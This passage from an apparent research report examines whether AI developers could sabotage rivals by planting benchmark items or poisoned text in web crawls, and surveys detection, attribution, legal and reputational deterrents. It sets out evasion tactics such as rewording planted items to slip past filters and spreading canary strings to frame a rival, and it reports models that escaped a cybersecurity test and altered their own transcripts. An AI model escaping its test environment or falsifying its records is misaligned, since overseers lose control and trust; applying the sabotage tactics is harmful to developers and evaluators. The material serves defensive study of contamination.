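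The known attacks are poorly suited to the motive. If the prize is worth $1 billion, a gain of 0.83 percentage points is worth about $8.3 million, before subtracting anything for the risk of being caught. That would cover about $44 for each of the roughly 190,000 comments needed to get 250 documents into a training set, and planting them could well cost less. But a backdoor planted this way wouldn't normally lower the rivals' scores. Leaking a 500-question benchmark would take about 55 million comments, which leaves 15 cents for each, and it would raise the rivals' scores at first.

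A developer that only wants a higher ranking has easier options than sabotage. It can tune its model to a benchmark's style, use more computing power on each answer or advertise the tests on which the model does best. Some of these practices are misleading, but none requires tampering with data that other companies use.

A developer that wants to discredit a rival's score may not need to plant anything either. So many test items have leaked by accident that the developer can look for signs of them in the rival's model and publish what it finds, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. Others may accuse it of bias, but it can do this openly and with little effort.

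## Detecting leaks and telling sabotage from accident or cheating

A developer that accuses a rival of training on a test, or wants to answer such an accusation, needs evidence of what was in the model's training data. The available methods depend mainly on whether the investigator can search that data or can only query the model. All of them look for signs that the model was trained on the test items, but none identifies who put those items in the data.

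### Searching the training data

Usually only a model's developer can search its training text. Of the 30 language models examined in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), only 9 had enough published information for outsiders to judge how much the training data overlapped with the tests.

Anthropic used three kinds of filter to remove leaked tests from Claude Opus 4.5's training data. One removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test. Another split tests and documents into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and removed documents with more than 40% overlap with a test. The third removed documents that contained known canary strings. Staff then searched the remaining text by hand for fragments of the tests.

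Some leaks still got through. In one transcript, Opus 4.5 attempts a problem from AIME, a US mathematics competition. Its working ends with the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model then gives 237, the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation. It found that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by AI models had remained in the training text.

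Spiesberger and colleagues tested how well such filters catch reworded items by applying several developers' published methods to the matches they had found in Olmo 3's data. Their reconstruction of Anthropic's method removed 0.78% of the CodeForces matches and 0.04% of the MBPP matches. All the methods together removed only 10.87% and 0.57%. An AI judge catches far more, but someone first has to narrow down the pairs it checks. Preparing even a sample of the training text for that step took two days on eight high-end AI chips.

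Overlap searches can also flag text that contains no leaked test questions. Yang and colleagues describe two different multiple-choice questions that a filter would match because their answer options follow the same pattern.

### Testing for familiarity

Outsiders who have only the model can try membership inference, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. It relies on models' tendency to predict text better if they have trained on it. However, models also predict simple or conventional text well without training on it.

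Researchers often measure these methods by their AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data gets a higher score than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) compared methods that use only a model's answers, and all of them scored about 0.5. With more advanced models, the methods flagged more texts from the training data but also wrongly flagged more texts from outside it.

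Access to the inside of the model helps somewhat. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect which code files a model had seen in training. Despite its name, the competition had nothing to do with data poisoning. Entrants developed their methods on StarCoder2, and the organisers tested those methods on new files and on a second model, Mellum. To stop entrants from relying on telltale keywords, the organisers trained a simple word-based classifier and kept only the files it misclassified.

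The winning method, SERSEM, gives more weight to comments, long names and other personal touches than to routine code, and it also examines the model's internal activity. It reached an AUC of 0.773 on StarCoder2 and 0.753 on Mellum, while every other method scored between 0.563 and 0.613. Even SERSEM would give only weak evidence of whether the model had seen a particular file. An investigator who wants to be almost certain about each flagged file would need a strict threshold, which would miss most of the files the model had seen.

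### Pooling evidence from a whole benchmark

A benchmark has hundreds or thousands of items, so weak signals from individual items can add up to a strong one. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, used 25 models to test three methods that pool signals this way. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct, though some of the rest were inconclusive rather than wrong.

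The method that did best in controlled conditions compares how well the model predicts the benchmark with how well it predicts similar text it has never seen. The two sets of text must be closely matched. When the researchers compared the training and test portions of MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, the method wrongly indicated that three OLMo 2 models had trained on both benchmarks, possibly because the two portions differ in style or difficulty. The method also missed real exposure, failing to flag the training portion of MedQA, a medical benchmark, for every medical model the team tested.

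A negative result may mean only that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest leak that an investigator has an 80% chance of detecting, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm:

smallest detectable share of items ≈ 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

Here m is the number of items, and e is the average score difference between seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores. If e is 0.5 and the benchmark has 500 items, the smallest detectable share is 2.486 ÷ (0.5 × √500) ≈ 22%, so a leak of 50 questions (10%) would probably go unnoticed. With 5,000 items, the smallest detectable share falls to about 7%.

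This is only a rough guide, because the formula's recommended sample sizes proved unreliable in all nine settings where the researchers checked them directly. They also found that exact copies left a stronger trace in a small model than paraphrases did, so rewording the items would help a saboteur evade both these tests and overlap filters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that holds only for the method and access used.

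### The order of the questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to limit false accusations. The order of a benchmark's items is often arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more likely than a shuffled one. The investigator compares the model's probability for the published order with its probabilities for many shuffled orders:

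p = (1 + number of shuffled orders that are more likely) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled orders tried)

If the published order beats all 99 shuffled ones, p is 1/100. A clean model would do this only once in a hundred tries.

The researchers also developed a stronger version that splits the benchmark into sections and combines the results. They tried it on a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose training text contained ten test sets, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. It gave very strong evidence of a leak for every test set that appeared at least 10 times, and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. It found little sign of leaks in four public models. But *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that the test flagged all but one of the open models in its study, on at least some datasets.

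The guarantee fails if the published order isn't arbitrary, for example because similar questions are grouped together. The investigator also needs the model's probabilities for long texts, which commercial services often don't provide. A more basic problem for detecting sabotage is that Oren and colleagues designed the test for accidental leaks of whole files. If somebody scattered the questions over many web pages, the model wouldn't learn their order, and the test would miss the leak.

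### Altered questions and unfinished ones

An investigator can also compare a model's score on the original test questions with its score on new ones of the same difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems modeled on GSM8K. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop.

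Some investigators instead compare a model's performance on problems from before and after its data cutoff. GPT-4 reportedly solved all ten coding problems in a set from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. But newer problems may also be harder, so Angulo and colleagues call such comparisons evidence rather than proof. Comparing a model's performance on each question and a paraphrase of it avoids this issue.

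A small gap does not prove that the model is uncontaminated. Training on altered test questions can also raise scores on unseen ones, so a saboteur who planted many variations could inflate scores on both old and new questions.

Asking a model to complete unfinished test questions can provide more direct evidence of a leak. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 54.6% of the problems, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly after seeing only part of each one. Neither model could complete any of the problems in a newer set, and Qwen's share of correct answers fell to 2%.

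Showing the model more of a question makes the completion test less reliable. When given 80% of the text, Llama completed 10% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release. It must have guessed those endings, so investigators need to compare its results with those on questions it cannot have seen. OpenAI used a more flexible version of this kind of test when it questioned rival models about SWE-bench Verified.

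### Traps built into benchmarks

Benchmark makers can prepare for leaks before they publish. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, add items that contain special markers, each paired with an answer option chosen at random. A model that has trained on the file will tend to choose those options whenever it sees the markers, while a clean model can only match them by luck. With ten options and eight markers, the probability that a clean model matches at least seven is:

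8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 0.00000073, or 0.000073%

The team tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a test set in which 10% of the items were marked. The method identified every contaminated model after a single training pass through the test set. But that pass was a short additional training stage, and the markers might have much less effect when scattered through a long pretraining run.

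*CapBencher*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, limits the score that an honest model can reach. It gives each question several correct answers and publishes only one, picked at random. The ferry question could ask for the weekly number of cars plus either 1 or 2, whichever the model prefers. Both 829 and 830 would be right, but only one would earn the point.

With two correct answers per question, even a perfect model should score about 50%. On 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of its score would be √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 16 questions. A model that got 600 right would be about six standard deviations above this 50% ceiling and would almost certainly have had access to the published answers. The ceiling affects all models equally, so the benchmark can still rank them.

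These traps could help a saboteur expose its rival. If it copied the published file into the shared crawl and the rival's model learned it, anyone could prove the leak with a tiny risk of error. But that risk is the probability that a clean model would give such answers by chance, so it doesn't measure how likely it is that the rival cheated. If the saboteur instead planted its own solutions to a CapBencher test, the rival's model would not exceed the ceiling, because the solutions wouldn't reveal which answers the test's makers had picked.

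### The record of canary strings

Canary strings became popular with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests released in 2022. Other benchmarks copied the idea, and some used the BIG-bench string itself so that existing filters would also catch their files. But many well-known tests never adopted one. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU among them.

By late 2024, people had found that several models could recite the string, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base (GPT-4 before post-training), according to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024). GPT-4-base could also reproduce large parts of the code for 4 of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested. In November 2025, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reported that Gemini 3 Pro could reliably produce the string too, and concluded that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.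 Claude Opus 4.5 could also recite the string.

Dave Orr, a Google employee, responded that Google does not filter out pages because they contain the canary string. It searches for the benchmark questions themselves, which also catches copies without the string. He considered this stronger than filtering by the string, though not perfect, and said he would do both. Critics replied that the string is an easy way to find related material, such as transcripts of models taking the tests.

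The Claude case is harder to explain, because Anthropic says it dropped documents containing canary strings, and sometimes whole collections of related documents. Its filter may have missed copies with unusual formatting, as its other filters did with some AIME pages, but nobody outside the company can check this.

A model can know the string without having trained on any test items, because people also quote it in articles and forum posts about AI evaluation. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* makes this point about Gemini. Knowing the string also doesn't show which benchmark leaked, because several share it. GPT-4-base's ability to reproduce the tasks is much stronger evidence that it trained on them. A model that doesn't know the string may still have trained on copies of the test items that omit it.

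This also makes it easy to frame a rival. A saboteur could spread the string on pages that contain no test items and wait for somebody to discover that the rival's model can recite it. Because the string is short, this might take far fewer pages than leaking a whole benchmark. The tactic would work only against developers that don't filter out such pages, and informed readers would give the discovery little weight.

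Canary strings can help benchmark makers trace how a leak happened. *AgentFairBench* (2026) describes a benchmark with the same string in its public code repository and on every unpublished test item. If a model can reproduce the string but its developer never had access to the repository, the benchmark's makers conclude that the private items have leaked. But the string could also have come from someone else's copy of the repository. Using different strings for the public and private files would make the inference stronger.

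### What accident, cheating and sabotage leave behind

Once an investigator has shown that a model was trained on test items, the developer's records are the best evidence of how they got there. If the items came from a web crawl, the likely explanations are accident and sabotage. If somebody at the company added a file of test items to the post-training data, cheating becomes more likely, but it could still be a mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items in Olmo 3's post-training data, although the model's developers report scores on that benchmark. The developers had published the data, and they have since corrected the error. If the dataset had been secret, the same discovery would look much more like cheating.

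Without those records, investigators have to rely on traces on the web. Common Crawl's old archives are particularly useful because nobody can alter them later. A page that first appeared online after the rival had collected its data cannot have caused the leak. But the first archived copy shows only that the page was online by that date, and the crawler misses so many pages that the text may have been online for months before that.

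The number and form of the copies can also help distinguish sabotage from accident or cheating. An accidental leak often consists of copies of the original file, or discussions between people who have a reason to care about the questions. A saboteur would need many copies to affect a long training run, so an investigator might find that the same questions appeared on dozens of unrelated sites within a few weeks, perhaps with the same unusual mistake in each. If the rival's model repeats that mistake, this links the model to those pages. Someone who cheats by adding test items to post-training data may leave no trace on the web.

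Domain records can show when somebody registered a site or took over a lapsed one, and sites run by the same people sometimes share servers or accounts. But registration services often hide owners' names, and a saboteur could hire a contractor. People also create many low-quality sites for reasons other than sabotage, such as earning money from ads. Even if investigators showed that one person planted the pages, they would still need evidence that the person worked for a developer.

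If every leading model except one has learned the leaked test questions, the developer of that one model may have planted them and kept those pages out of its own training data. It may also have had better filters or different data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 leaks are sabotage, and that exactly one leading model is unaffected in 90% of the sabotage cases and 10% of the others. An investigator would then see this pattern in 9 sabotage cases and 99 others, so only about 8% of the leaks with this pattern would be sabotage.

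A better test would compare planted items with ordinary leaks from the same benchmark. A good filter should remove both, so it would be more suspicious if a model showed signs of training on the ordinary leaks but none of the planted items. A careful saboteur could avoid this pattern by training on some of the planted text, but that would do some damage to its own model. An internal list of pages to exclude would be even stronger evidence, if the developer made it before anyone else had reason to suspect those pages.

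### False victims and hidden saboteurs

A developer that cheated by training on a test could claim that a competitor had planted the questions in its web data. Copies of popular benchmarks are all over the web, so it could easily find some to cite as evidence. It could also publish copies itself, but crawl archives might show that these appeared too late to have been in the training data.

The size of the gain is another check. Judging by the leak experiments, a few copies of a benchmark in the archives probably can't explain a 20-point gain after a long training run. A gain that large would suggest contamination during post-training, where the developer has more control over the data. It could still be sabotage, since the developer might have downloaded a dataset that somebody else had deliberately contaminated. Nobody can calculate the expected gain precisely, though, because it also depends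 on the model's size.

A saboteur wants planted copies to look like ordinary reposting, which is already common. A missing canary string isn't good evidence of sabotage, since other people also remove these strings, as Han and colleagues found. Innocent users may also repost the planted copies, which makes the original source harder to trace.

A few copies are easy for a saboteur to hide but may have no effect. A campaign large enough to affect a commercial model's score would leave more pages for investigators to connect. This trade-off is weaker in post-training, where fewer copies are needed.

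### The search for real cases

There appears to be no documented case of an AI developer planting test items to harm a competitor. Most known accusations are of developers trying to raise their own models' scores. For example, critics accused Meta of deliberately training its Llama 4 models on benchmark data, which Meta denied. Neither the activists' poisoned text nor the fake-tool switch in Claude Code involved leaking a test to damage a rival.

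How much this absence proves depends on how likely a real case would be to come to light. If each case had an independent chance d of becoming public, the probability that all n cases would remain secret is:

(1 − d)ⁿ

If d is 5%, the probability that ten cases all stay secret is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, and for a hundred cases it is about 0.6%. The 5% is an assumption, and d could be much lower, because investigators usually stop once they have shown that a model has seen a test, and few have any reason to look for the owner of a homework site.

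The absence of cases is therefore good evidence against frequent, clumsy sabotage, which would probably have left some public trace by now. It is weak evidence against quiet attempts by a few developers, and weaker still against attempts that failed. If planted pages never reached a rival's training data, they would not have produced a strange score for anyone to investigate.

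## Preventing and deterring sabotage

Investigators can often show that a model has seen a test, but rarely who planted the questions. An unidentified saboteur can't be penalised, so the most dependable defences are those that work without knowing who is responsible. For test scores, that means using tests that planted text can't affect.

### What different kinds of test protect against

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to the protection each one defeats. In this table, each type gets past the usual remedy for the type above it:

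| Type | What reaches the model | What stops it | What doesn't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | Keeping items private or removing them from training data | – |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | Checking where items come from, or writing items that combine several sources | Keeping items private |
| Temporal | The outcome the model has to predict | Asking about events still unresolved when the training data ends | Checking where items come from |
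| Distributional | Many problems of the same kind | Altering items or generating new variants | Writing new items after the training data ends |
| Acquired | An answer the model finds during the test | Isolating the test, removing stray answers and reviewing transcripts | Any protection applied to training data |

A private test set therefore closes only one of the five routes, but that route is the main one for a saboteur. A saboteur could instead spread the documents the questions are based on, such as medical case reports, but these are often already public, and a rival's model might learn something useful from them.

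Newly written test questions protect a score because nobody can leak a question into training data before it exists. The protection ends once the evaluator publishes the questions and a developer collects new text.

Generated variants last longer. An evaluator could change the earlier ferry question so that the ferry holds 24 cars and makes nine crossings a day from Monday to Saturday and five on Sunday. The answer is then 24 × (6 × 9 + 5) = 1,416, and a model that had memorised 828 would get it wrong. With 50 possible capacities and ten possible values for each number of crossings, one template gives 5,000 questions. Training on many problems of the same type can still raise scores, as the MuSR experiment showed. To check for this, Angulo and colleagues suggest that evaluators choose harmless alterations before the test and report scores on both the original and altered versions.

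Isolating a test from the web blocks leaked answers and misleading pages, but it also prevents evaluators from testing how well a model searches the live web. An evaluator can instead use a saved collection of pages, which forces a saboteur to plant its pages before the evaluator saves the collection. Isolation doesn't remove answers left inside the test environment, such as those in the project histories in SWE-bench Pro.

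A capable agent may also break out of its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. Angulo and colleagues consider preventing such escapes an unsolved problem. They recommend monitoring the boundary of the test environment separately, partly because agents in this incident altered their own transcripts.

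None of these tests protects the model itself. If poisoned text made a rival's model worse at mathematics, a private mathematics test would correctly give it a lower score, and the saboteur would benefit.

### What evaluators disclose

Readers need to know which protections an evaluator used, but few evaluators tell them. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents, including developers' system cards, benchmark papers and independent evaluation reports. None covered all five types of contamination. Of the 38 documents included in the disclosure figures, only 5% gave full details of protection against direct leaks, and none did so for source documents. Among documents in which the model could look things up, 5% gave full details of protection against acquiring answers during a test.

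The coders often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of kappa, which in its simplest form is:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the eight things coded, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. When one coder repeated some of the work, that coder's two sets of answers agreed at 0.84.

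Some of the low kappa values make the coders' disagreement look worse than it was. For leaks through source material, the coders agreed on 79% of documents, yet kappa was zero. Almost every document left the subject out, so they would have agreed about as often by chance. For answers acquired during a test, the disagreement was real, and much of it was about whether the category applied at all. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but it is fairly clear that full disclosures are scarce.

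Angulo and colleagues propose publishing a short form with each score, where an evaluator can answer "unknown". Outsiders couldn't verify the answers, but a developer that had recorded its protections and doubts before a leak came to light could better defend itself against an accusation of cheating.

### Who holds the private test

Keeping test questions secret stops outsiders from seeing them but can favour an insider. The best-known example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't get permission until shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model. Epoch then announced the partnership, but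 only later explained who owned the problems and who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about the arrangement.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch described a verbal agreement that the material would not be used for training. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, criticised the plan to withhold only the solutions to a further 50 problems, since OpenAI would still see the questions. A company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them.

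The scores give no clear sign that OpenAI trained on the solutions. In the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5.2 Pro, with 18% and 50%. But an insider can benefit without training on the solutions, by using the problems to choose between versions of a model or to decide which skills to improve. Either could raise the model's score on the hidden problems too.

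An insider could also sabotage rivals by leaking the private problems it holds or publishing misleading pages about them, because Epoch lets models search the web during the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* defends allowing web search because the problems aren't public and looking up papers is legitimate. Splitting the problems into those OpenAI can see and those it can't offers some protection. If a rival did suspiciously well only on the problems OpenAI could see, the few people with access to them would be the likely suspects.

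Evaluators also reveal private questions to a developer whenever they test its model on its own servers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch ran a DeepSeek model through another hosting company for data security. Evaluators can't do this with models that only their developers host.

In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the original 350. The errors may have lasted longer because the problems were secret and few people could check them. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

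Epoch AI's *Open Problems* describes a newer benchmark that avoids most of the problem. Epoch alone owns it, with support from Schmidt Sciences. Nobody had solved its problems when Epoch chose them, and a program checks each proposed solution, so there was no answer key to leak. Anyone can buy access to the checking programs, though only OpenAI has done so. A buyer can presumably check its model's attempts in private. Each problem also loses much of its value as a test once somebody publishes a solution.

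### Computer misuse laws

A company that publishes false text on its own website is doing something close to ordinary publishing. No court appears to have ruled on whether doing this to damage a competitor's AI model is illegal.

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted a closely related part of this ban narrowly. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) summarises the test as whether a technological barrier keeps the person out. A saboteur who waits for a rival's crawler to collect planted text bypasses no barrier and takes no information from the rival. But Kilovaty argues that tricking a model past its built-in restrictions can count as unauthorised access, so hidden instructions to a rival's agent might carry more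 legal risk than false answers.

Section 1030(a)(5)(A) fits poisoning better. According to the official text on govinfo, it covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of information and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt, among other things, that the defendant intentionally impaired data, a program or a system.

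*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) concluded that poisoning probably violates this provision, but it considered a customer who sends harmful inputs to a service that learns from them. If the text is on the saboteur's own page, it is hard to prove that the saboteur caused the transmission, since the rival's crawler requested the page. The link is weaker still if Common Crawl collects the page and the rival downloads the archive, perhaps months later. A prosecutor could reply that the saboteur's server did send the text, and that a company willing to receive a page hasn't agreed to let it damage a model.

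Damage may also be hard to prove. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) found no clear point at which an AI system with open-ended purposes counts as damaged. A gibberish backdoor would be a fairly strong case of damage, but leaked test items would be a weak one because the model still works normally. A page that misleads an agent during a test doesn't change the model, and according to the 2020 analysis, liability is unlikely when an input merely tricks a system into a wrong answer.

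A saboteur might claim that its pages were a security experiment. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) cites a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, but a plan to hurt a competitor would not qualify.

The saboteur could also use robots.txt, the standard file for telling crawlers to stay away, and argue that any company that took the text had ignored the warning. People have traditionally treated these files as voluntary guidelines, but Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that some recent scholarship would hold violators accountable under contract or tort law. The warning could therefore weaken the rival's case, although crawlers that obey it would not collect the text.

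In the UK, an offence under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an unauthorised act in relation to a computer. *Computer misuse offences* explains that the person must know the act is unauthorised and, in the version of the offence closest to poisoning, intend to impair a program or the reliability of data. Impairing reliability is a good description of what poisoned text does, but the unauthorised act is harder to prove because the saboteur has every right to edit its own website. Prosecutors would have to argue that the edit caused an unauthorised change on the rival's computers, even though the rival chose to collect the page.

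A saboteur that broke into somebody else's website to plant the text would be easier to prosecute. Breaking in is ordinary hacking, and prosecutors wouldn't need to prove that any model had changed.

### Other legal claims

A rival could also rely on laws about business conduct. This table gives the main options in the US, with the EU and UK equivalents for competition law, and the element that would probably be hardest to prove:

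| Law | Hardest element |
|---|---|
| False advertising (Lanham Act, section 43(a)) | The planted page was commercial advertising or promotion |
| Unfair methods of competition (Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5) | The pages harmed competition, rather than just one company |
| Interference with business (state law) | The saboteur acted wrongfully and thereby cost the rival particular business |
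| Fraud (state law) | The rival reasonably relied on the false text |
| Monopolisation or an attempt at it (Sherman Act, section 2) | The saboteur had monopoly power or was dangerously close to it |
| Abuse of dominance (Article 102 of the EU treaty, or the UK's Competition Act 1998) | The saboteur was already dominant |

Only the commission can enforce section 5. The market power requirements would probably exclude a developer trying to catch up with the leaders, even though it might have a strong motive for sabotage.

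Tomlinson, Patterson and Torrance, in *Turning Fake Data into Fake News*, consider fraud, nuisance, libel and several other claims against people who corrupt training data. They imagine competitors in an arms race to influence what models say about their products. They expect intent and the link between the planted text and the harm to be hard to prove for several of these claims. Reliance would also be hard to prove in a fraud case, since a developer that collects billions of pages knows that many contain errors. They also recognise free speech as a limit, and a US court might hesitate to punish someone for publishing incorrect puzzle solutions.

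The saboteur takes a bigger legal risk if it publicly accuses the rival of cheating. The accusation is a statement to customers about a competitor's product, so false advertising law applies to it much more clearly than to an anonymous homework page. But it would be true that the rival's model had seen the test, so the rival would have to prove that the saboteur planted the questions and that hiding this made the accusation misleading.

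A lawsuit can produce better evidence, because US courts can order a company to hand over internal messages and records, or a domain registrar to identify a customer. The rival first needs enough evidence to keep the case from being dismissed, and an unusual score alone probably wouldn't be enough. Civil claims also have a lower standard of proof than criminal charges, so they are more likely to succeed when the evidence is incomplete.

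The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning but makes the provider of the attacked system responsible for guarding against it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring and education, to have appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks. Article 55 requires cybersecurity protection for the most powerful general-purpose models. Neither article penalises a company that plants poisoned text. A victim that reports an attack might have to explain why its defences failed, which gives it a reason to keep quiet.

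### Reputation, retaliation and staff

A developer might fear losing customers' trust more than losing a lawsuit. The public can act on suspicion without waiting for proof, but that also means innocent developers can lose trust. Being blamed deters sabotage only to the extent that it is more likely for the guilty:

deterrent = loss from being blamed × (chance of blame if guilty − chance of blame if innocent)

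Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of being blamed if it plants the text and a 25% chance if it doesn't. Sabotage then adds only 5 percentage points to its risk of being blamed. This increase exceeds the break-even chance of being caught in the basic five-developer illustration, but not in the close race.

FrontierMath shows that reputational pressure works better when there is documentary evidence. Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but critics could cite the contract and the late disclosure. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitting that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness. Epoch promised to disclose funding and access in future. Critics have much less evidence to cite when the source is an anonymous website.

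Retaliation in kind works badly when the victim doesn't know who attacked it. In the earlier example of a leak that spared one leading model, only about 8% of such cases were sabotage, so a victim that retaliated against that model's developer would usually harm an innocent company. Poisoning a shared crawl in return would also harm uninvolved developers, and possibly the victim's own later models. The threat of retaliation is more credible when the victim can target it precisely, for example by sending altered answers to accounts that are copying its model, but the victim must still identify the right accounts.

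The saboteur's own staff may be a greater danger to it. An employee with messages or a list of excluded pages could supply the attribution that outside investigators lack. If each of ten people involved had an independent 3% chance of talking in any year, the chance that at least one would do so within three years is:

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

With only two people, it falls to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a large campaign would probably be hard to keep secret. AI agents could reduce the number of people needed to write and publish the pages, though their logs might give investigators more evidence.

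### Sharing warnings

Of the deterrents considered here, sharing warnings about planted pages depends least on attribution, because developers can do it without knowing who made the pages or being able to prove a motive. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of noticing a set of pages. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%, and if it shares the addresses, all five can remove the pages from their data. The benefit would be smaller if the developers used similar filters and so missed the same pages, but sharing would still reduce what a saboteur gains.

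AI companies could use the Frontier Model Forum to warn each other about poisoned web pages and leaked tests. *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which founded the forum with Microsoft in 2023, have begun using it to share information about unauthorised distillation. Nothing in the report suggests that they use it for warnings about poisoned pages or leaked tests.

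Distillation is an easier subject for cooperation because the companies accused of it are outside the forum and large-scale copying leaves records of accounts and requests. In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Maldonado says that campaigns with thousands of fraudulent accounts probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But she points out that prosecutors often can't reach people abroad, and that US law provides no systematic way for the government and the targeted companies to share intelligence.

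A saboteur might be a member of the forum. It would then learn which of its pages others had found and could change its methods. It could also report good pages as poisoned so that its rivals would discard them. Members could limit the harm from false reports by sharing evidence along with the addresses and checking a sample before removing anything. They would also have to be careful about acting together against a suspected saboteur, because an agreement among competitors to shut out another company can break competition law.
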